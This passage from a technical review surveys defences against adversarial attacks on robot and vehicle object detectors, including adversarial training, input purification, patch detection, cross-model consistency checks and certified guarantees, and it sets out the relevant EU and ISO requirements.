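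The calculation fails if one attack affects both sensors. Wang and colleagues propose checking camera detections against LiDAR, but they acknowledge that this isn't a fundamental defence and cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues on objects that evade both. Li and colleagues list the fragility of sensor fusion as an overlooked problem in robot safety. Some attacks don't need to perturb a detector. Printed text can work as an attack if a robot reads it as an instruction, and *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) shows that plain repeating patterns can shift the distances that stereo cameras measure.

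The first reading has better support for attacks that hide stop signs from cars without taking the whole system into account, and much less for attacks involving pedestrians, false signs or drones that follow a target. None of these experiments put a complete self-driving car, with several sensors and control of its own brakes, in front of a printed attack on a real road. The findings also lack independent confirmation, since researchers at the University of California, Irvine led the stop-sign simulations, the tests on four cars and the drone flights.

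### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, explicitly covers adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not set a maximum success rate for attacks or require a particular test.

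These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars. Under the Act, the European Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under vehicle-approval law.

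The EU Machinery Regulation (EU 2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers robot arms and many mobile robots, but not ordinary cars. Its Annex III requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". A printed patch could plausibly count as such an attempt. Because the requirement concerns attempts that lead to a hazardous situation, a manufacturer would need evidence about the machine's movements as well as its detector's score.

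Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address road vehicles:

- ISO 21448 concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example when a camera system fails to recognise an unusual sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a deliberate attack falls outside its scope, although the same weakness in the detector may fall within it. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.
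- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, concerns the safety of AI components in road vehicles. It addresses unsafe behaviour of the vehicle that results from errors or insufficient performance in those components.

Both ISO documents and the Machinery Regulation cover hazards rather than mAP. For road vehicles, the car tests come closest to assessing hazards because they used finished products, but they recorded only a dashboard display at 8 km/h. The simulations recorded violations and collisions, but with a simulated car and a known detector. A manufacturer would need to test for violations and collisions on the complete vehicle, with realistic speeds and braking, and with attacks designed for that vehicle's tracker, memory and sensors.

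## Which defences work, and what can be guaranteed?

A robot's memory and other sensors can compensate for some attacks, but a manufacturer can also try to make the detector more robust. Adversarial training has the most evidence behind it. It keeps a detector partly working under attacks that would otherwise cut its mAP to almost zero, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Mathematical guarantees also exist, but the one for faint perturbations only covers changes about a hundred times smaller than those a typical attack can make. How far a defence without a guarantee can be trusted depends on the attacks used to test it. The most informative test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

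### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the loss small on clean images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst image within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,\theta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimum is the usual training problem. Each round of training has three steps:

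1. Take a batch of training images with their correct boxes and labels.
2. Run PGD against the detector's current parameters to find a perturbation for each image.
3. Update the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed images.

Adversarial training has to compute perturbations using the detector's current parameters, because a perturbation that fools the detector early in training may be harmless later. This slows training. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. But the trained detector has the same structure and runs at the same speed as a normally trained one, which matters on a robot with limited computing power.

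### The February 2026 benchmark

Winter and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the detector trains on a set of images attacked in advance. They fine-tuned a YOLOv3 for 50 epochs on VOC2007 images altered by the same attacks as in their transfer tests. The table shows mAP on the VOC2007 test set at an IoU threshold of 0.5. OSFD, which distorts a detector's features, used YOLOv3 as its surrogate. EBAD, which is designed to change predicted labels, appears at two strengths.

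| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8% | 6.0% | 19.3% | 18.1% | 6.6% | 63.7% |
| Clean images | 75.8% | 17.1% | 32.7% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1% | 35.4% | 48.0% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 73.0% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 72.2% | 66.3% | 67.4% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 66.8% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
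| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 65.2% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

Compared with fine-tuning on clean images, training on OSFD images raised mAP under OSFD from 8.3% to 69.1% but lowered mAP on clean images from 75.8% to 73.5%. The main weakness of this training was against the strongest EBAD attack, under which mAP was 53.5%. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised that figure to 64.8% and barely lowered mAP under OSFD. Winter and colleagues attribute the benefit of mixing to the different errors the attacks cause, since OSFD disturbs both position and label, while EBAD mainly disturbs the label. Training on Phantom Sponges, a single universal perturbation, helped least against the other attacks.

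Adding clean images to the training set reduced robustness much more than it improved clean accuracy. When only 25% of the images were attacked with CAA, the detector regained about two points of clean mAP, but its mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

These results probably overstate the protection, because the test images seem to have come from attacks on the original YOLOv3, not on each defended version. The OSFD-trained detector scored 73.9% on images attacked by CAA with ε = 10, slightly more than on clean images, and an attack computed on that detector would be unlikely to raise its score. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between training and test images, but an attack made for the old parameters would also lose some of its effect after any retraining, as TOG did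 on a second YOLOv3.

The benchmark therefore measures resistance to an attacker who has the old model, or a similar one, and can't compute a new attack. This is realistic for some robots, but the benchmark doesn't show what would happen if the attacker obtained the defended model and ran OSFD on it.

### A defence that failed when the step size changed

An earlier re-evaluation shows how much a reported result can depend on the test. RobustDet adds a small network that estimates whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's convolution filters accordingly. Its developers reported an mAP of 41.5% under an attack on the classification loss. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, attacked the released model with the same perturbation budget, 8/255, and measured an mAP of 0.7% on VOC at an IoU threshold of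 0.5. An undefended SSD detector scored 1.3% under attack.

Li and colleagues changed only the step size of PGD. Earlier tests used steps as large as the whole budget, so a single update could move a pixel from its original value to a limit. They used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. RobustDet's extra network recognised large perturbations, but several small updates evaded it. The attacker needed the network's gradients but no special knowledge of how it worked.

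A later test by Chen and colleagues was somewhat more favourable. They rebuilt a Faster R-CNN with the RobustDet method, trained it on driving images and attacked it with 40 rounds of PGD at ε = 16/255. Its mAP under attack was 6.2%, compared with 0.18% for the ordinary version, but its mAP on clean images was 19.8%, compared with 30.2%. They acknowledge that better training settings might improve both scores. The filters also made the model large and slow, at 643 MB and 11 frames per second.

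### Robust backbones and the DETR family

Developers usually start a detector from a backbone that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most adversarial training for detectors begins with such an ordinary backbone and introduces attacked images only when the detector learns to find objects. Li and colleagues instead start from a backbone that learned ImageNet through adversarial training. They reason that adversarial training needs a lot of data, and detection datasets are small. The recipe has two steps:

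1. Take an adversarially pre-trained backbone, several of which are free to download.
2. Train the whole detector on attacked detection images, updating the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

The second step matters as much as the first. With a Faster R-CNN on VOC and a budget of 8/255, the recipe gave an mAP of 69.7% on clean images and 32.2% under an attack on the classification loss. Raising the backbone's learning rate to its normal value reduced these scores to 54.2% and 21.2%, little better than with an ordinary backbone. Fast updates probably overwrite the robust features before the rest of the detector has learned to use them.

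Li and colleagues also trained DN-DETR, a DETR-family detector that, like DINO, learns from deliberately displaced boxes. The table compares it with two convolutional detectors on COCO. All three have a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, first on clean images and then under an attack on the classification loss with a budget of 4/255.

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
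|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2% / 0.1% | 41.2% / 18.6% | 49.3% / 25.5% |
| FCOS | 60.9% / 1.4% | 35.6% / 17.7% | 46.6% / 25.2% |
| DN-DETR | 61.9% / 0.2% | 44.8% / 18.4% | 49.1% / 27.7% |

Adversarial training works about as well on a transformer detection head as on the others. It raised DN-DETR's score under attack from 0.2% to 27.7% but lowered its score on clean images by almost 13 points. The three detectors scored within three points of one another under attack, so the detection head made little difference. The backbone mattered more, as DN-DETR scored 32.0% under attack with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone that is also more robust as a classifier.

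Even with these defences, detectors are weakest on small objects, including the distant pedestrians and stop signs that a vehicle most needs to detect early. On small objects, the three ResNet-50 detectors with robust backbones scored 5–6% under attack, compared with 12–16% on clean images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

Unlike the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, these tests attacked the defended detectors themselves, using their full gradients, which is why Li and colleagues call the attacks adaptive. However, the attacks used only 20 rounds of PGD on three versions of the detection loss. The AFOG experiments showed that a detector that seems robust under one loss can fail badly under another, so 27.7% is best read as an upper limit on DN-DETR's robustness. The tests included no patches or attacks on the encoder's attention, and neither backbone was a transformer.

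The defended detectors were also vulnerable to transferred attacks. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, without using DN-DETR's gradients, left the adversarially trained DN-DETR with 33.9%. They did about 70% as much damage as the white-box attack. Both detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone. Perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with a ConvNeXt-T backbone did slightly less damage, leaving DN-DETR with 35.8%.

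To shorten training, the recipe uses FreeAT, which updates both the network's parameters and the perturbation to the pixels with gradients from the same backward pass. It repeats each batch four times so that the perturbation has time to grow. Li and colleagues report that full PGD training gives about the same robustness, but they list its training time as "20×", compared with a "2×" schedule for their recipe. On an NVIDIA 3090, a desktop graphics card, the ConvNeXt-T versions of the resulting detectors ran fast enough for live video, at 20 frames per second for DN-DETR and about 25 for the other two. Making the backbone deeper and halving the number of encoder layers raised DN-DETR's score under attack from 32.0% to 32.8% without slowing it down.

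*LipSSD* builds parts of a one-stage detector so that their output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in their input, a property known as a Lipschitz constraint. Such a limit can in principle support a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but the paper claims only better results under white-box attacks and leaves the rest of the detection pipeline largely unchanged.

### Cleaning the image before detection

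Purification is meant to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the detector. The simplest method is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Winter and colleagues describe it as an incomplete defence that needs to be combined with others. They also describe a learned version, in which an encoder maps clean and attacked images to similar features and a decoder rebuilds a clean-looking image for the detector. A "critic" network helps the encoder learn this mapping during training.

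Purification can look much better than it is if the attacker ignores it. Resizing alone, for example, removed most of AFOG's effect on DETR. An adaptive attacker would put the purifier $g$ inside the loss and look for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(x+\delta),\,\theta,\,y\big).$$

If $g$ is a neural network, the attacker can backpropagate through it. JPEG compression has no useful gradient because it rounds its values, but the attacker can run the real compression in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function when computing the gradient. If the purifier adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, just as expectation over transformation averages it over viewing angles.

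Zhu and colleagues compared purification with two other defences against CamoShift, their attack on visible-infrared detectors. On aerial images, the attack hid 78.4% of the targets from an undefended YOLOv8.

| Defence | Targets hidden |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| Input purification | 74.5% |
| Denoising of the detector's features | 73.3% |
| Adversarial training | 52.1% |

The paper doesn't describe adapting CamoShift to these defences. The attack's success rate without a defence also matches the paper's result for a patch computed on a different detector, COMO, so the attacker may not even have used YOLOv8's gradients. Under these mild conditions, purification reduced the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points. Part of the reason may be that CamoShift also moves the object in the infrared image, which purification can't undo. Purification might do better against patches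 alone. Adversarial training helped most, but the attack still hid more than half of the targets.

### Finding and removing patches

A printed patch is easier to locate than a faint perturbation, because it occupies one region and often looks unlike its surroundings. Winter and colleagues describe three defences that use this:

- Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then removes the marked area and fills it in. It learns from noisy-looking patches, which limits its use against natural-looking ones.
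- Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are varied and hard to predict. An autoencoder refines the outline of the suspicious region.
- PAD needs no training. It looks for regions that are unrelated in meaning to the rest of the scene and that differ sharply from the pixels around them.

The entropy of a region is $H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$, where $p_v$ is the share of its pixels with value $v$. For one colour channel, it ranges from 0 for a plain grey wall to 8 bits for a region in which 256 values are equally common. Many adversarial patches have high entropy, but so do leaves, gravel and printed text, so removing high-entropy regions could delete part of a real object.

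An attacker who knows about the entropy check can add a penalty for high entropy to the patch's loss. The smoothness penalty that many physical attacks already use also tends to lower entropy. Attackers can also make patches that fit the scene. CamoShift gives its patches the texture of rust or dried mud, and the umbrella pattern that fooled commercial drones looks like a small standing person. Winter and colleagues find Jedi and PAD more promising than SAC against realistic patches, but their review gives no success rates, adaptive tests or running times for any of the three, so it offers little basis for relying on them in a robot.

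Training can also be designed to counter patches. Winter and colleagues mention Meta Adversarial Training, which trains a detector against universal patches, and a method that makes the detector rely less on surrounding context. The second method is meant to counter patches placed beside an object instead of on it.

### Checking one task against another

Some defences only flag a possible attack and don't alter the image. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed comparing an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object. Their outputs mostly match on a clean image, but a perturbation made for one model usually causes different errors in the other.

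A detection counts as consistent if both models report the same class in the same place, for example with an IoU above 0.5. If there are $M$ consistent pairs, $N_{\text{det}}$ objects from the detector and $N_{\text{seg}}$ from the segmentation model, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}} = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}}+N_{\text{seg}}}, \qquad C_{\text{det}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}}, \quad C_{\text{seg}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

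Suppose the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and seven objects match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only four match, the score falls to 8/48, or 0.17. The system raises an alarm when the score is below a chosen threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Every pair exceeded 85%, and the best reached 99.9%. Surprisingly, the best pairs had similar architectures and backbones. Attacks transferred well between them but caused the two models to detect different nonexistent objects in different places. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect but did less damage.

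Unlike most of the defences above, this one was tested against an attack designed to defeat it. The attacker minimised the accuracy of both models while making their candidate boxes more alike, with a weight $\beta$ on the second goal. The table shows the results for one pair of models. The paper gives no IoU threshold for the mAP values.

| Attack | mAP of detector | mAP of segmentation model | Consistency score |
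|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 19.8% | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04% | 7.1% | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2% | 0.01% | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12% | 0.37% | 0.34 |
| On both, with matching outputs | 1.2% | 2.7% | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the consistency score from 0.10 to 0.52 and still left both models almost useless. The check kept an AUC of 0.95 with $\beta$ = 0.995. This is good evidence that the defence doesn't collapse as RobustDet did, but the developers designed the attack themselves and write that its loss function could be improved.

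An AUC also doesn't show how often the alarm would sound by mistake. At 20 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean one false alarm every five seconds on average. The robot would need a rule for combining alarms over time, and a safe response to a real one. Chen and colleagues' check doesn't restore the missing detections, so the robot would have to slow down or rely on other sensors. An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose to stop the robot.

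The whole-image score also barely changes when the detector misses one pedestrian, which is the most serious error for that person. Suppose the segmentation model finds 20 objects and the detector finds all of them except one person. The score is 38/39, or 0.97, which is higher than the average for clean images. The PGD attacks in the experiment, by contrast, caused many errors at once. Chen and colleagues say that the check also caught a physical patch that hid traffic signs, but its success there would depend on how many other objects were in view. Comparing the models' outputs object by object would avoid this problem but could cause more false alarms.

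The check needs fairly few computing resources for a defence that runs two networks. The pair took up 350 MB and ran at 20 frames per second, faster than the rebuilt RobustDet on the same hardware. The paper also reports a "detection rate" of 99.9% for the check and 19% for RobustDet, but these rates measure different things. The check's rate is the share of attacked images that it flagged, while RobustDet's is the share on which it still produced roughly correct detections.

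Another kind of check looks for objects that don't fit their surroundings. SCEME, as Winter and colleagues describe it, learns which objects usually appear together and flags images that break the pattern. But an attack called ADC fools a detector while keeping the false labels plausible enough to pass such checks.

Robotics researchers have also built methods for detecting attacks on other vision tasks. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (March 2026), Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu address semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class but doesn't separate individual objects. They report results only for FGSM, the one-step attack, and test no adaptive attack, although they cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks bypassed such methods. The segmentation model's accuracy collapsed under FGSM, but this shows the need for a defence more than the quality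 of theirs. The study therefore provides little evidence about how to protect object detectors.

### Guarantees by median smoothing

A stronger attack could change any of the results so far, but not a certified robustness guarantee, which is proved for all perturbations within a stated limit. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such guarantee for object detectors.

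They run the detector on many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and take the median of each output. Let $f$ be one output, such as the position of a box's left edge, and let $G$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. The $p$-th percentile of the noisy outputs, $h_p(x)$, is the value that $f(x+G)$ stays below with probability $p$. For any perturbation whose L2 length is less than $r$,

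$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_{p}(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{r}{\sigma}\big), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{r}{\sigma}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The outer percentiles come from the clean image with noise added, so the defender can estimate them without knowing the attack. For the median, $p$ = 0.5 and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ = 0. If the attack is as long as the noise level, $r = \sigma$, the limits are $\Phi(-1)$ and $\Phi(1)$, or the 16th and 84th percentiles.

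Suppose that the left edge of a pedestrian's box has a median position of 102 pixels over the noisy copies, a 16th percentile of 98 and an 84th percentile of 107. No perturbation of length $\sigma$ can move the median outside the range from 98 to 107, because the perturbation only shifts the centre of the noise, and the shifted noise still overlaps heavily with the original. The edge lies at or below 107 in 84% of the noisy copies of the clean image. A shift of one standard deviation can reduce that share to 50% at worst, so the median can't pass 107. The same argument gives the lower limit.

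The guarantee weakens quickly as the attack grows:

| Attack length divided by noise level | Range that must contain the attacked median |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31st to 69th percentile |
| 1 | 16th to 84th percentile |
| 1.44 (setting used by Chiang and colleagues) | 7th to 93rd percentile |
| 2 | 2nd to 98th percentile |

A median suits this purpose better than a mean because a few extreme outputs can shift the mean a long way but hardly affect the median.

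A detector returns a list of boxes that varies in length, so Chiang and colleagues first assign the boxes to fixed places in the list. They group the boxes by class and by location on a 3 × 3 grid, then sort each group by position in the image. Otherwise, the first box might be a car in one noisy copy and a dog in the next. They also use a separate network to remove some of the noise before detection. The guarantee still holds because the proof treats everything after the noise is added as one function.

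Each of a box's four coordinates then has a certified range. The box counts as certified if its label can't change and the worst box within those ranges overlaps the true one with an IoU above 0.5. For a correctly placed box of 100 × 200 pixels, if each coordinate can move 10 pixels either way, the worst box is 80 × 180 pixels, with an IoU of 0.72. If each can move 20 pixels, the worst box is 60 × 160 pixels, with an IoU of 0.48, which is too low to certify.

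On COCO, with YOLOv3 as the base detector, smoothing lowered the clean mAP from 48.7% to about 32% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The certified mAP, a lower bound on the score under any perturbation of length up to 0.36, was 4.2%. It was below 2% with Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The smoothed detector may be more robust than the proof shows. A DAG attack within the same limit reduced recall by only 1.1%, but it used just five noise samples to estimate each gradient, and a better attack might reduce recall further.

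### How small the certified changes are

The noise level was 0.25 and the certified length 0.36, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. An attack with a budget of 8/255 on a 640 × 640 colour image can change 1,228,800 values, so its L2 length can reach

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{1{,}228{,}800} \approx 34.8.$$

An attack of length 35 is almost 100 times the certified length of 0.36. A change of length 0.36 spread evenly over the image would alter each value by less than a tenth of one step on the 0–255 scale, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. If the change were concentrated in one place, it could alter only about 130 values, or 44 pixels, by the full eight steps. Raising the noise level to match an attack of length 35 would drown out the image.

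The method is also too slow for a robot. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, so detection takes 2,000 times as much computation. A detector that normally handles 25 frames per second would need 80 seconds per frame if it processed the copies one after another. *LipSSD* describes such methods as difficult to deploy where delay is critical. Chiang and colleagues also judge the certified scores to be far below what real applications require.

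Formal verification can also provide guarantees, by calculating limits on a network's output directly, without random noise. According to *LipSSD*, earlier work has used it to bound the worst-case IoU of detectors that find a single object. This is a limitation for street scenes, which usually contain many objects.

### Guarantees against patches

A patch can change a few pixels completely, so a limit on the L2 length of the change is of little use. Changing every value in a 6 × 6 square from one extreme to the other gives a length of 10.4, about 29 times the certified limit. Guarantees against patches instead limit the area that the attacker controls and allow any colours inside it.

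DetectorGuard, which Winter and colleagues describe, protects against patches that hide objects. A robustly trained image classifier estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If it finds an object that none of the detector's boxes covers, the system flags a possible attack. One way to build such a classifier is to let each of its features depend on only a small part of the image, which limits how many features a patch can corrupt. In DETR's attention layers, by contrast, one token can influence all the others.

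ObjectSeeker removes the patch's influence by masking it, without needing to know what it looks like or where it is. The argument behind a guarantee of this kind is short:

1. The defender runs the detector on many versions of the image, each with a different region covered.
2. The system combines the results and keeps an object that the detector finds in at least one version.
3. To certify an object, the defender considers every position that a patch of the stated size could have. For each one, there must be a version in which the mask covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the object.

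In that version, the pixels are the same with or without the patch, so the detector's output is the same too. Even an attacker who knows everything about the defence can't change that output, so adaptive tests are unnecessary within the guarantee's stated limits.

Suppose a pedestrian is 200 pixels tall in the image and has a patch on the chest, between 60 and 110 pixels from the top of the head. Masking everything above the patch's lower edge leaves 90 pixels of legs, and masking everything below its upper edge leaves 60 pixels of head and shoulders. The pedestrian passes the test for this patch position if the detector recognises a person from either part. The test fails if the patch covers most of the body, which is one reason a full-length adversarial coat or a large umbrella may fall outside the guarantee.

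The guarantee also covers only some of the errors that matter to a robot. Keeping every object that appears in any version of the image makes it harder for a patch to hide a real object but easier for it to create a false one, since the patch remains visible in many versions. Cars that remember a sign until they have passed it would be sensitive to such false detections. A box based only on a person's legs may also be much smaller than the person. A drone that sets its distance by the size of the box could still fly too close, unless the guarantee limits the error in size.

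Because ObjectSeeker uses the detector as a component, the same reasoning can apply to convolutional and transformer-based models. Running time grows with the number of masks. If a detector takes 40 milliseconds per image, 20 masked versions would take 0.8 seconds in sequence, far less than the 80 seconds for median smoothing. A car at 50 km/h would travel 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, but a powerful graphics card could shorten the delay by processing several versions at once. Winter and colleagues report neither running times nor certified scores for DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker.
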